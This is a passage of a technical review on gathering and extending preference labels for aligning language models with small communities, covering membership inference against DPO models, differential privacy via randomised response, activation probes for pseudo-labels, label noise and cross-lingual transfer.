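Participants may have given harsher ratings because they guessed the researchers wanted them. Munir and colleagues counter that ratings also became more varied. Their entropy, a measure of spread that can reach 2.32 bits on a five-point scale, rose from 1.88 to 2.05. This evidence is reasonable but not decisive, because the average on the religious posts rose from 2.53 to 3.33 with little change in spread, as guessing would also produce. On the immigration posts, which more than half the participants rated, agreement was slightly higher after the conversation.

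The researchers knowingly accepted a risk of distress. They invited participants to recall their own marginalisation, then had them read posts written to be plausibly hateful. Several participants described discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. An ethics board approved the study, and participants could withdraw at any time. The researchers meant the five-turn limit and a closing message to reduce the burden on participants.

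The researchers also list "no follow-up pressure" on thin answers about sensitive subjects among their safeguards. This seems to conflict with their instructions to the model. Its first question was supposed to pick up on the most specific or emotionally loaded thing the person had said. If an answer had 12 words or fewer, the model had to stay on the subject and ask for a concrete memory. But a short answer may be a polite refusal. In 2 of the 12 conversations they analysed closely, the model kept following up in this way until the end. Five of the 12 narratives also contained something that the participant hadn't expressed.

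The study doesn't include a well-being question like those in the annotator surveys described earlier, so it can't show whether the safeguards worked. On a support forum, the same technique would mean asking a member to remember a relapse just before she compares replies about relapse. Her labels might be more informative, but remembering the relapse would distress her.

The study is also relevant to the psychotherapy personas. Munir and colleagues cite research in which a model given a person's profile reproduced only a small part of the variation among real annotators. If people's labels depend on what they have in mind when they read, a fixed profile will miss some of that variation.

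### What a finished model gives away

A dataset of answers to any question can expose the people who gave them, and so can a model trained on it. Membership inference means trying to work out from a trained model whether a particular record was in its training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tried it on preference pairs in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*.

Their attacker already has the prompt and both replies, and can run both the finished model and its reference model. The attacker computes how many times more probable each reply has become and subtracts one result from the other:

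$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

In the relapse example, the warmer reply had become 2.7 times as probable and the list of advice 2.7 times less probable, so the difference is about 2.3. The difference would usually be closer to zero for a pair the model never saw. DPO widens the gap between these two ratios, so it tends to leave a trace of each pair in the model.

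Feng and colleagues measured success by the probability that the attack scores a random training pair higher than a random unused one, so chance is 0.5. On Stack Exchange questions and answers, the attack reached 0.93 against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters after DPO, but only 0.52 after reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, where the language model never trains on the pairs directly. It still reached 0.86 to 0.88 when the reference was a larger or smaller model related to the original. It did much worse on film reviews, an easier task for the language models, scoring 0.50 to 0.56 against those with 3 billion parameters or more, even after DPO.

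The theoretical analysis also implies that the risk rises as the dataset shrinks, which is a problem when annotations are scarce, especially for a developer who chooses DPO. Reinforcement learning looks safer on this evidence, and it also achieved a higher average reward in the Stack Exchange test.

A successful attack reveals that a pair was in the data, but not who labelled it. On a small forum, members might recognise the post and guess who labelled it. An attacker who knew the two replies but not which was preferred could also check which one the model had become more likely to produce. That would be a clue to the label but not proof, because a reply's probability can rise for other reasons.

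### Randomised response

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what an observer sees. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, apply it to the preference label alone. In the local version, software on the labeller's own device randomises each label before the developer receives it. If $R(y)$ is the randomised report of a true label $y$, then for any two labels $y$ and $y'$, and any report $z$,

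$$P[R(y)=z] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[R(y')=z]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At $\varepsilon = 0$, each possible report has the same probability whatever the person chose, so the report reveals nothing about the choice. Larger values allow the report to depend more on the true choice.

Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, is the simplest way to meet this condition. The device keeps the true label with probability $p$ and reverses it otherwise. A report of "frank reply" then has probability $p$ if the member preferred the frank reply and $1-p$ if she preferred the guarded one. The definition requires $p \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)$. The developer wants as many true labels as this permits, so $p$ takes the largest allowed value:

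$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 2.718 divided by 3.718, or about 73%. Someone who thought the two choices equally likely before seeing the member's report could be only 73% sure of her real preference afterwards. She could do the randomising herself with a die, by reversing her answer whenever she rolls a one. That leaves five labels in six unchanged on average and corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.6.

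Members who give guarded answers out of fear also corrupt some of the labels, but the developer doesn't know how many. With randomised response, the developer knows the error rate and can correct for it. If a share $q$ of members prefers the frank reply, the expected recorded share is

$$s = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

When 70% prefer the frank reply and $\varepsilon$ is 1, about 59% of the reports will favour it. Subtracting 0.27 and dividing by 0.46 recovers the 70%, apart from sampling error.

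Chowdhury and colleagues build the same correction into the training loss. At $\varepsilon = 1$, they multiply the loss for the reported label by 0.73 and subtract 0.27 times the loss for the opposite label. In the relapse example, the loss was 0.60 for the true label and 0.80 for its opposite, so the corrected loss is 0.22 if the device reports the true label and 0.42 if it reverses it. The average over many randomisations is 0.28, or 0.46 times the true label's loss. The reversed labels therefore weaken the training signal without reversing its direction. Their proofs cover a simple reward model with fixed features, and they tested the method only on synthetic data.

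### How many labels privacy costs

The correction removes the bias, but dividing by $2p-1$ magnifies the random error. With $n$ labels and an evenly split preference, the variance of the estimate is $0.25/n$ without privacy and $0.25/[n(2p-1)^2]$ with it. Equal precision therefore takes $1/(2p-1)^2$ times as many labels, which is about 4.7 times as many at $\varepsilon = 1$, where $2p-1$ is 0.462. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) has the same factor in its proof for a form of RLHF, with randomisation reducing the effective number of labels from $n$ to $(2p-1)^2n$.

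| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | True labels kept | Labels needed for the same precision | What 500 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 16.7 times as many | 30 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times as many | 107 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 times as many | 290 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.2 times as many | 410 |

Protection at $\varepsilon = 3$ requires few extra labels but doesn't hide much, since an observer can be 95% sure of each answer. Stronger protection requires many more labels. The figures in the table are for an even split. If 90% of members agree, it takes about 11 times as many labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ to match the precision of unprotected ones.

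A forum with a few hundred willing members can't simply collect more labels, as a large company might. If the developer makes up the shortfall by asking members to judge more pairs, they have to read more distressing material, and they may be the people who most need protection from it.

Privacy adds less error if labellers trust the developer. In the central version of label differential privacy, the developer sees the true labels and adds noise during training. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the extra error then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many labels cut it to a quarter instead of a half. But this wouldn't reassure the MTurk worker who feared that requesters would send the police, because the requester would still see the answers. Wu and colleagues add that some labellers may be legally unable to share raw feedback.

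Randomised response works better for a single question with a lopsided answer than for hundreds of close comparisons. The psychotherapy survey could have used it to ask which of the five qualities mattered most. With five options and $\varepsilon = 1$, each person would report their true choice about 40% of the time and each of the other options about 15% of the time. Empathy, which 62.7% of people put first, would then receive about 31% of the reported answers, while a quality that 15% put first would receive about 19%. With 335 respondents, empathy would very probably still rank first.

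### When one person gives many labels

Repeated answers weaken the protection. Suppose that a member's answers to nine pairs all depend on whether she wants frank talk about bingeing, and she always prefers it. Each report has only a 73% chance of being true at $\varepsilon = 1$, but an observer who takes the majority of the nine will be right about 93% of the time.

In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) therefore protect all of a person's labels together. Their example is investment advisers whose judgements of a model's recommendations could reveal their strategies and appetite for risk.

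Dividing a person's privacy budget across several labels, the obvious method, can produce a worse dataset than collecting one label from each person. If each person gives $m$ labels, the device randomises each one with a budget of $\varepsilon/m$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and ten labels each, only 52.5% of the labels stay unchanged. One label from each of 200 members is then worth about 43 unprotected labels in total, while ten from each, or 2,000 labels, are worth only about 5.

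Zhang and colleagues avoid this by computing the change to the model that each label would produce and averaging these changes for each person. Their algorithm then checks that most people's averages lie close together, drops outliers and adds noise in proportion to the remaining spread. Averages over more labels fluctuate less, so extra labels from the same person can reduce the error. However, the developer has to see the true labels, and dropping outliers may remove people with unusual preferences.

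The tests suggest this remains difficult in practice. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write summaries, using 1,800 users with 50 labels each. At $\varepsilon = 3$, GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the SFT model in only 39% of comparisons, so the private preference training made it worse. The win rate rose to 63% at $\varepsilon = 8$ (ties are not reported separately). But at that setting, one person's labels can change the odds of an outcome by a factor of nearly 3,000, so the privacy guarantee is very weak. A forum with 200 members would also need more noise, because each person makes up a larger share of the data.

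### What a hidden label leaves exposed

Label differential privacy treats the prompt and the replies as public. Chowdhury and colleagues justify this by noting that prompts usually come from existing public datasets. The assumption fails if the prompt is a member's own account of her relapse, or if labellers write their own prompts, as they did for Community Alignment. Reversing a label leaves her account in the training data, where a membership attack may still detect it.

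The protection also doesn't cover what the group has in common. If a study finds that nearly all members of a forum prefer frank replies about bingeing, anyone who knows a person belongs to the forum can guess her preference, whether or not she took part.

The labeller still has to read both replies before her device can randomise her choice, so the randomisation can't prevent any distress from reading them. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it also takes nearly five times as many judgements to learn the same thing as it would without randomisation.

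## Extending a few hundred labels with a model's internal activations

Randomised response at $\varepsilon = 1$ makes 500 labels about as informative as 107 unrandomised ones. Galatolo and Beloucif instead use up to 500 labels to produce 50,000 more. Their method relies on activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads. Each layer produces a long list of these numbers for each token and passes the lists to the next layer. The list for the last token of a reply can contain information from the prompt and the whole reply.

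If a model's activations differ consistently between the replies people choose and those they reject, a very simple classifier could learn the difference from a few examples. Galatolo and Beloucif use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

### From labelled pairs to pseudo-labels

The developer needs an SFT model, a small set of labelled pairs and a much larger pool of unlabelled ones. The developer runs the model on each labelled prompt with its chosen reply and saves the last token's activations as $h^+$, then does the same with the rejected reply to get $h^-$. Galatolo and Beloucif usually took activations from three layers near the middle of the model.

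The probe is $f(h) = \sigma(Wh + b)$, where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{probe}} = -\sum_i \big[\log f(h_i^+) + \log(1 - f(h_i^-))\big]$$

An untrained probe that gives every reply a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1.39 per pair. If it then raises the warmer reply about relapse to 0.6 and leaves the list of advice at 0.5, the loss for that pair falls to 1.20.

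For an unlabelled pair, the probe computes a probability for each reply. The reply with the higher probability becomes the chosen one, $y_w$, and the other the rejected one, $y_l$. Probes were 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate at ordering a pair than at classifying a single reply as chosen or rejected, perhaps because the prompt affects both replies' activations in similar ways and its effect cancels in the comparison. Dropping the pairs on which the probe was least confident barely improved the labels, so Galatolo and Beloucif kept every pair.

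The developer then runs DPO or a similar method on the pseudo-labelled pairs. Training the probe takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. Labelling the pool adds about 70% to preference training time, although a better implementation could reuse computations that training needs anyway.

### What a probe finds that a prompt doesn't

Galatolo and Beloucif also asked instruction-tuned models to label the pairs directly, using a written rubric. The table compares their pairwise accuracy with that of probes on the pretrained versions of the same models. The preferences in HH-RLHF come from people, and those in Nectar and UltraFeedback come from GPT-4.

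| Model | HH-RLHF: judge / probe | Nectar: judge / probe | UltraFeedback: judge / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 49.6% / 57.7% | 49.8% / 75.3% | 50.2% / 62.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.7% / 61.5% | 66.7% / 79.0% | 54.4% / 60.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.2% / 58.2% | 85.0% / 77.7% | 63.4% / 62.6% |

The smallest model's activations contained information about all three sets of preferences that its verdicts didn't reflect. Automatically rewriting its rubric over 300 trials changed the accuracy of those verdicts by at most 0.2 points. The Gemma judge did better than its probe on Nectar and slightly better on UltraFeedback, but the labels in both datasets came from another language model. On the human labels, every judge scored near chance and every probe did better.

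The probe's simplicity doesn't always help. A larger classifier, fine-tuned on the same 500 labels, reached 85.5% on Nectar with the smallest model, ten points above the probe. It scored five points below the probe on UltraFeedback and about the same on HH-RLHF.

A probe could also be accurate because the model memorised the labels during initial training. To rule this out, Galatolo and Beloucif tested Llama 2, which was released four months before Nectar, and its probe still reached 78.3% accuracy.

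In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that probes usually judge text better than prompts to the same model. All their models had been through instruction or preference training, and their supervised probes used 5,000 labelled examples. They also built probes without labels, by finding the main direction in which activations changed when the model read opposite verdicts on the same pair. These probes did well on text quality and common sense, but they find whatever distinction is most prominent in the model, so a community with unusual preferences would still need labels to build a probe that reflects them.

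A probe trained on HH-RLHF could exceed the 63% agreement that Galatolo and Beloucif treat as a ceiling. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the data, reports that figure as the average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. It measures how well the researchers predicted the crowdworkers' choices, whereas a probe is trained on those choices. The probes scored 57–62%, roughly matching the researchers.

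Some of the probe's accuracy may come from crude cues such as length. Its errors on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated in pairs of similar length. Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that these are the most subjective cases, but a probe that relied partly on length would show the same pattern. Such a probe might misjudge two replies to the frightened forum member, which could easily be equally long and differ only in warmth.

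### How many human labels the probe replaces

Galatolo and Beloucif tested whether the pseudo-labels were useful by comparing two ways of using the same 500 labels from HH-RLHF. One model trained on them directly with DPO, and the other trained on 50,000 pairs labelled by a probe fitted to those 500. They then gave the direct method more labels while keeping the probe at 500. Qwen 2.5 14B judged the models' responses to 500 prompts. Each cell below gives the percentages of wins and losses for the model trained on the probe's labels, and the rest are ties.

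| Model | Direct training on 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 2,500 labels | 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47–29 | 47–41 | 35–56 | 36–57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38–38 | 33–39 | 30–56 | 26–66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41–30 | 40–34 | 33–51 | 27–62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34–30 | 36–30 | 30–43 | 27–59 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28–30 | 29–27 | 15–47 | 13–60 |

With 500 labels each, the probe method won on four of the five models, but only two of those wins are convincing. Its lead on Gemma was 0.4 points, or two prompts out of 500, and its lead on the 1-billion-parameter Llama could easily be chance.

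Direct training overtook the probe somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for four models, and before 1,000 for Gemma. So under DPO, the probe with 500 labels matched direct training on at most a few times as many, a much smaller saving than the ratio of 500 to 50,000 suggests.

At the wages estimated for Community Alignment, the 500 to 2,000 extra labels needed to match the probe would cost roughly $700 to $9,000. A well-funded project might pay for them. A support forum has a better reason to use the probe, because its members would have to read another 1,000 to 4,000 replies to provide the extra labels.

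The forum might need fewer than 500 labels. In another test, the probe-labelled model won or tied about 77% of comparisons with the SFT model when the probe had 250 labels, and 81% when it had 500. The model began to improve only after the probe had about 100 labels. Randomised response at $\varepsilon = 1$ would reduce 500 labels to the equivalent of about 100, which would be barely enough.

### Why wrong labels hurt DPO

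A probe with 60% accuracy contradicts the existing label on two pairs in five. DPO has particular trouble with such errors because of how it weights each pair. The strength of a pair's push on the model is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x,y_l) - h(x,y_w)]\big)$$

where $h(x,y)$ is again the log-ratio from the DPO loss, not an activation. This weight is the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite of the label. When the log-ratios in the relapse example differ by 20, the modelled probability that a person prefers the warmer reply is 0.88. A correct label then has a weight of 0.12, but a wrong one has a weight of 0.88 and pushes seven times as hard. *ROPO* (2024) warns that this weighting can amplify the effect of wrong labels.

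DPO also treats every label as certain. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a reply that 80% of people would prefer. If the dataset contains only one or two judgements of it, every judgement may favour it. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so the optimal gap is infinite whatever the value of $\beta$. If a pair's only label comes from a probe and is wrong, the loss widens the gap in favour of the worse reply in the same way.

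Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much wrong labels hurt training on summaries and dialogue. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted a chosen share of its labels and trained a 770-million-parameter model on them with DPO. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% wrong labels but made it worse at 50%.

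On this evidence, the probes on HH-RLHF are close to the steep part of the curve, so a few points of accuracy could make a large difference. The comparison is rough. HH-RLHF's labels contain errors, so the probe may be right on some pairs where it disagrees with them. But the probe's mistakes may also follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer replies, and the model can learn a pattern more easily than random errors.

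### Label smoothing and the rise in ties

Label smoothing tells DPO to expect mistakes. The developer chooses a share $\alpha$ of labels to treat as wrong and mixes the losses for both orders:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$$

In the relapse example with log-ratios of 1 and −1, the two losses were 0.60 and 0.80, so the smoothed loss at $\alpha = 0.25$ is 0.65. This loss is lowest when the modelled probability is $1-\alpha$, and widening the gap between the log-ratios past that point increases it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the minimum is at a gap of about 11 for $\alpha = 0.25$ and about 4 for $\alpha = 0.4$.

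Galatolo and Beloucif tried this on their smallest model, comparing it with one trained on all 50,000 original labels:

| Smoothing $\alpha$ | Probe wins | Probe loses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 57.2% | 24.4% |
| 0.25 | 25.4% | 40.0% | 34.6% |
| 0.4 | 24.6% | 32.8% | 42.6% |

The reported share of wins and ties together rose from 37% to 67.2%. Three quarters of that gain came from ties, while wins rose by only 7.6 points, and the probe-labelled model still lost more often than it won. With ties counted as half a win, its score rose from 27% to about 46%. Losses fell by about half, which is useful, but this may be mainly because smoothing kept the model from changing much.

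In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) argue that smoothing leaves a bias in the loss. Their alternative subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it, like the correction for randomised response. They tested it by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from data with 40% of the labels reversed. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews after 1,000 training steps, with 1 as the maximum. Smoothed DPO scored 0.83, ordinary DPO 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels.

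That correction assumes that labels flip at random at a known rate. Randomised response guarantees this, but a probe doesn't. Galatolo and Beloucif didn't try the correction on probe labels.

### The trouble with IPO

Galatolo and Beloucif also trained models with three alternatives to DPO. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, replaces DPO's endless widening with a fixed target:

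$$\Big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the target difference is 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred reply over the other by about 148. The best difference would shrink to 1 if 40% of the labels for a pair were wrong and to 0 if half were, so training with IPO on random labels should in theory leave the model roughly unchanged.

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) comes from machine translation. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on individual replies marked good or bad. The table shows how many of the five models had a probe-labelled version that won more comparisons than it lost, excluding ties. The Qwen 2.5 judge decided every comparison.

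| Method | Against 50,000 original labels, HH-RLHF | Against SFT model, HH-RLHF | Against random labels, HH-RLHF | Against random labels, Nectar | Against random labels, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| IPO | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CPO | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| KTO | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on probe labels lost to IPO models trained on random labels in all ten cases, often heavily. The 3-billion-parameter Llama, for example, won 9% of its comparisons on Nectar and lost 86%. These results make it hard to accept Galatolo and Beloucif's conclusion that IPO tolerates noisy labels best, which they base on IPO sometimes beating models trained on 100 times as many human labels.

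Probe errors alone can't explain this, because the probe's accuracy on Nectar was high and the original labels sometimes did worse. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama on Nectar, the IPO model trained on probe labels beat the one trained on original labels by 73% to 1% but lost to the one trained on random labels by 69% to 12%, so better labels apparently produced a worse model. IPO may have damaged the models at the chosen settings, with random labels doing less harm because their updates largely cancelled out. Galatolo and Beloucif used the same learning rate for every method, which may not have suited IPO. They compared IPO with the SFT model only on HH-RLHF, so this explanation remains untested.

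In the film review experiment by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, IPO also failed to outperform ordinary DPO by the end of training, scoring 0.82.

Probe labels beat random labels most consistently with KTO, but some of these wins may reflect the weakness of the randomly labelled model more than the quality of the probe labels. With Gemma on HH-RLHF, the probe-labelled KTO model beat the randomly labelled one by 74% to 2% but beat the SFT model by only 44% to 41%, so random labels seem to have damaged KTO badly. DPO's smaller wins over random labels, such as 48% to 43% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on HH-RLHF, suggest that probe labels help, but not by much.

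Four people also compared responses from three of the setups. For DPO, they agreed with the automated judge that models trained on the 50,000 original labels were better. Gemma trained on probe labels beat Gemma trained on random labels by 42% to 28%, while the same two versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama tied at 28% each. For IPO with the same Llama, the people preferred the probe-labelled model to the randomly labelled one by 53% to 26%, whereas the judge had favoured the randomly labelled one by 54% to 28%. The human check covered only about 250 pairs split across six comparisons, so it casts doubt on the judge's IPO results but doesn't settle the matter.

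### What standard alignment may erase

Galatolo and Beloucif took conversations from PRISM, the preference dataset with participants from many countries, and grouped them by the participants' location and age. They then plotted the activations for chosen and rejected replies. The two sets of activations had clearly separate centres in the pretrained version of a small Llama model, but the centres were much closer together in the released version, which had undergone standard alignment. Of the findings in this section, this one has the largest consequences for minority communities.

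On the usual datasets, alignment instead moved the centres up to 40% further apart. Galatolo and Beloucif infer that aligning a model to one population's preferences can make it unable to recognise another's. Such a model would be a poor judge for the second population, and better instructions might not help, because the model would no longer represent the distinction internally. If so, a developer working with a minority community would do better to train a probe on a pretrained model than to ask an aligned model to judge responses.

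The evidence for this is thin. It consists of plots, with no table comparing probe accuracy on PRISM before and after alignment. On the usual datasets, the distance between centres changed considerably while accuracy mostly changed by less than three points, so a probe might still separate PRISM's chosen and rejected replies after alignment, even with the centres close together. The released models have also had both instruction and preference training, so the plots can't show which stage caused the change.

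Galatolo and Beloucif then tested the whole method on the preferences of people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They trained a probe on 500 labels from this group, used it to label about 27,000 PRISM pairs, and trained two models with each of the four methods. They trained the comparison models directly on all the group's available labels. An LLM judge might not share the group's preferences, so they used an encoder to measure how closely each model's replies resembled the group's reference replies.

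The probe-trained models' replies were closer to the references in six of eight cases. Gemma with IPO had the largest gain, 29%. With DPO, the probe-trained versions of both models scored slightly lower than the comparison models. But the 29% gain is a rise of 0.058 on a scale where identical texts score 1. The reported changes imply that the comparison models scored about 0.20 to 0.24, so neither approach produced replies much like the references.

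Similarity is also weak evidence of preference, because embeddings can reflect topic more than tone, and the test didn't measure whether the new replies were closer to the group's chosen replies than to its rejected ones. The probe-trained models saw many more conversations, which might have changed their style regardless of the labels. A comparison with randomly labelled PRISM pairs could have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the extra conversations. The test shows that the method can run on a small group's labels, but not that members of the group would prefer the result.

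### The people and pairs it still requires

Someone from the community still has to judge the first few hundred pairs, and the probe then extends those judgements to many more. With 500 labels and a pool of 50,000 pairs, each label influences the order of about 100 other pairs. If the most vocal members of a forum supply most of the labels, their preferences will affect the whole training set. Galatolo and Beloucif recommend representative sampling and a check for harmful preferences before extending any labels.

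The form of the question can also affect how often labelers agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall judgement. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. A forum could ask members only which reply is more supportive, and leave judgements of medical safety to clinicians.

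The probe also needs a pool of pairs in which at least one reply is good. If both replies in every pair are generic health advice, the probe can pick the less generic one but can't add what both lack. In the HH-RLHF tests, the 500 labelled pairs and the 50,000 unlabelled ones came from the same dataset. A forum would more likely have to train a probe on its own conversations and apply it to pairs written for other people, where it could be less accurate.

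Other methods relax this requirement. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses a few labelled pairs to set a score threshold, then marks single replies as good or bad, so the pool needn't contain pairs. *Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) trains a model on a small labelled set with DPO, then has the model generate and judge new replies. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses a few labelled examples to adjust a model's activations so that it can score replies without further training. All three still need labels from someone in the community.

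## Borrowing preference data from other languages

A probe needs a few hundred judgements from the right people. Developers have none for many languages but hundreds of thousands for English. A reward model trained on English labels might work in other languages, because the language model it is built from was trained on text in many of them.

In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) paired a request for help hotwiring cars with a safe and an unsafe response, then translated all three into Hindi and Bodo, a language of north-east India. They scored the responses in each language with an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. The safe response scored higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored −3.64 and the unsafe one scored −2.45. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap implies a 77% probability that a person would prefer the unsafe response.

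The same reward model did little better on 700 translated pairs from a safety dataset than on that single request. Its pairwise accuracy was 54% in Bodo and 44% in Santali, another Indian language. The Santali figure is too far below 50% to be plausibly due to chance, so a language model trained on those scores would learn to favour the worse response slightly more often than not.

Developers have four main ways to borrow preferences, and each depends on a different assumption.

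| Route | Needed in the target language | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Translate preference pairs | A good translation system | The better reply is still better after translation |
| Reuse a reward model | Labelled replies to guide it, 1,000 in RELIC | The reward model understands the language well enough to tell replies apart |
| Learn a starting point from several languages, then adapt it | About 100 preference pairs | A little training is enough to get from the other languages' preferences to the new one's |
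| Train on the model's own output | Plenty of native text, and some prompts | The model already writes the language well, and a judge understands it |

### Guiding a reward model with examples

Ghosal and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and put labelled examples from related languages with more data, such as Hindi and Bengali, in front of each prompt. Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in their input, which is called in-context learning.

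Random examples barely helped and sometimes hurt, so RELIC trains a retriever, a small model that selects them:

1. Take a reply in the target language that carries a label of good or bad.
2. Find the 25 good and 25 bad examples in a related language whose embeddings lie closest to it, and form all 625 combinations of one good and one bad example.
3. Put each combination in front of the prompt and let the reward model score the reply. The best combination is the one that gives a good reply its highest score, or a bad reply its lowest.
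4. Train the retriever to rank that combination first.

The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy without examples and with the ones RELIC selected.

| Language | Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Helpfulness and harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Question answering (WebGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3% → 64.3% | 50.3% → 62.9% | 51.7% → 57.9% |
| Santali | 43.8% → 67.9% | 61.0% → 66.3% | 45.9% → 60.3% |
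| Manipuri | 47.9% → 62.8% | 59.3% → 68.3% | 48.9% → 62.5% |
| Odia | 62.5% → 77.7% | 50.1% → 67.4% | 53.2% → 65.9% |

On the safety pairs, average accuracy rose from 52% to 68%. The same training method reached 64% without the related languages' examples, so borrowing added only about 4 of the 16 points.

RELIC also needs 1,000 labelled replies in the target language, which is as much reading as 500 preference pairs. Ghosal and colleagues avoided that work by translating English data and checking the translations by hand. A real community would have to label the replies or accept someone else's labels. At 68% accuracy, nearly a third of the pairs are still in the wrong order. Ghosal and colleagues didn't train a language model on the improved scores, so it isn't clear how much the gain would help in training.

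### Translating the pairs themselves

Translating English preference pairs is simpler, and developers often do it. But ordinary machine translation can corrupt code, web addresses and structured data. It also tends to work line by line, so the translated sentences may not fit together.

In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) instead told Llama 3.1 405B to translate only the prose and to handle each prompt or response as a whole. A second model graded every Hindi translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and the researchers kept only those with full marks on all five criteria. They also checked whether each response still suited its prompt.

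Of 200,000 preference examples translated by Llama, 100,000 passed the filter, compared with 80,000 when Google's translation service translated them. The grader was also a version of Llama, so it may have favoured Llama's translations, but at least half the data failed a fairly basic check in both cases.

Paul and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effects of the translator, the filter and the English data. For example, they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model on 200,000 English examples plus 20,000 to 100,000 translated ones, and compared this with training on Hindi alone. They tested the models on Hindi versions of benchmarks for conversation, instruction following and mathematics, and concluded that selective translation is practical and effective. But Hindi is a favourable case because large models already handle it fairly well.

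Language models often refuse to translate harmful content, so the researchers used Google's translation service for the unsafe examples, about 5% of the total. A frank post about bingeing or self-harm might well be among these, and it would then get a cruder translation even though such material most needs a careful one.

### Ranking English and translated replies together

A model trained mostly on English may answer a Swahili prompt in English. DPO on Swahili pairs doesn't directly discourage this, because both replies in each pair are in Swahili. *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO), which trains on four replies to each prompt, ranked from best to worst: the chosen reply in the target language, the chosen reply in English, the rejected reply in the target language and the rejected reply in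 English.

Four replies form six pairs, and the ranking part of the loss adds up a weighted DPO loss for each:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{above}\ j} \Delta_{ij}\,\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x,y_i)-h(x,y_j)]\big)\big]$$

Here $h$ is again the log-ratio from DPO. In the main version, the weight $\Delta_{ij}$ grows with the difference between the two replies' intended grades and shrinks as the model places them further apart in its own ranking. Lee and colleagues add an SFT loss on the best target-language reply to raise that reply's probability, which plain DPO doesn't guarantee.

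The order of the four replies is a value judgement. Placing a good English reply above a bad Swahili one makes sense for a bilingual reader, but not for someone who reads only Swahili.

The researchers took 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, had GPT-5 translate them into each language, and trained on 90% of them. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred each trained model's answers to those of its SFT version on 805 questions (ties are not reported separately).

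| Model | Indonesian: DPO / CRPO | Swahili: DPO / CRPO | Bengali: DPO / CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.9% / 64.5% | 38.1% / 43.7% | 35.7% / 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.4% / 68.4% | 47.0% / 62.2% | 36.9% / 55.7% |
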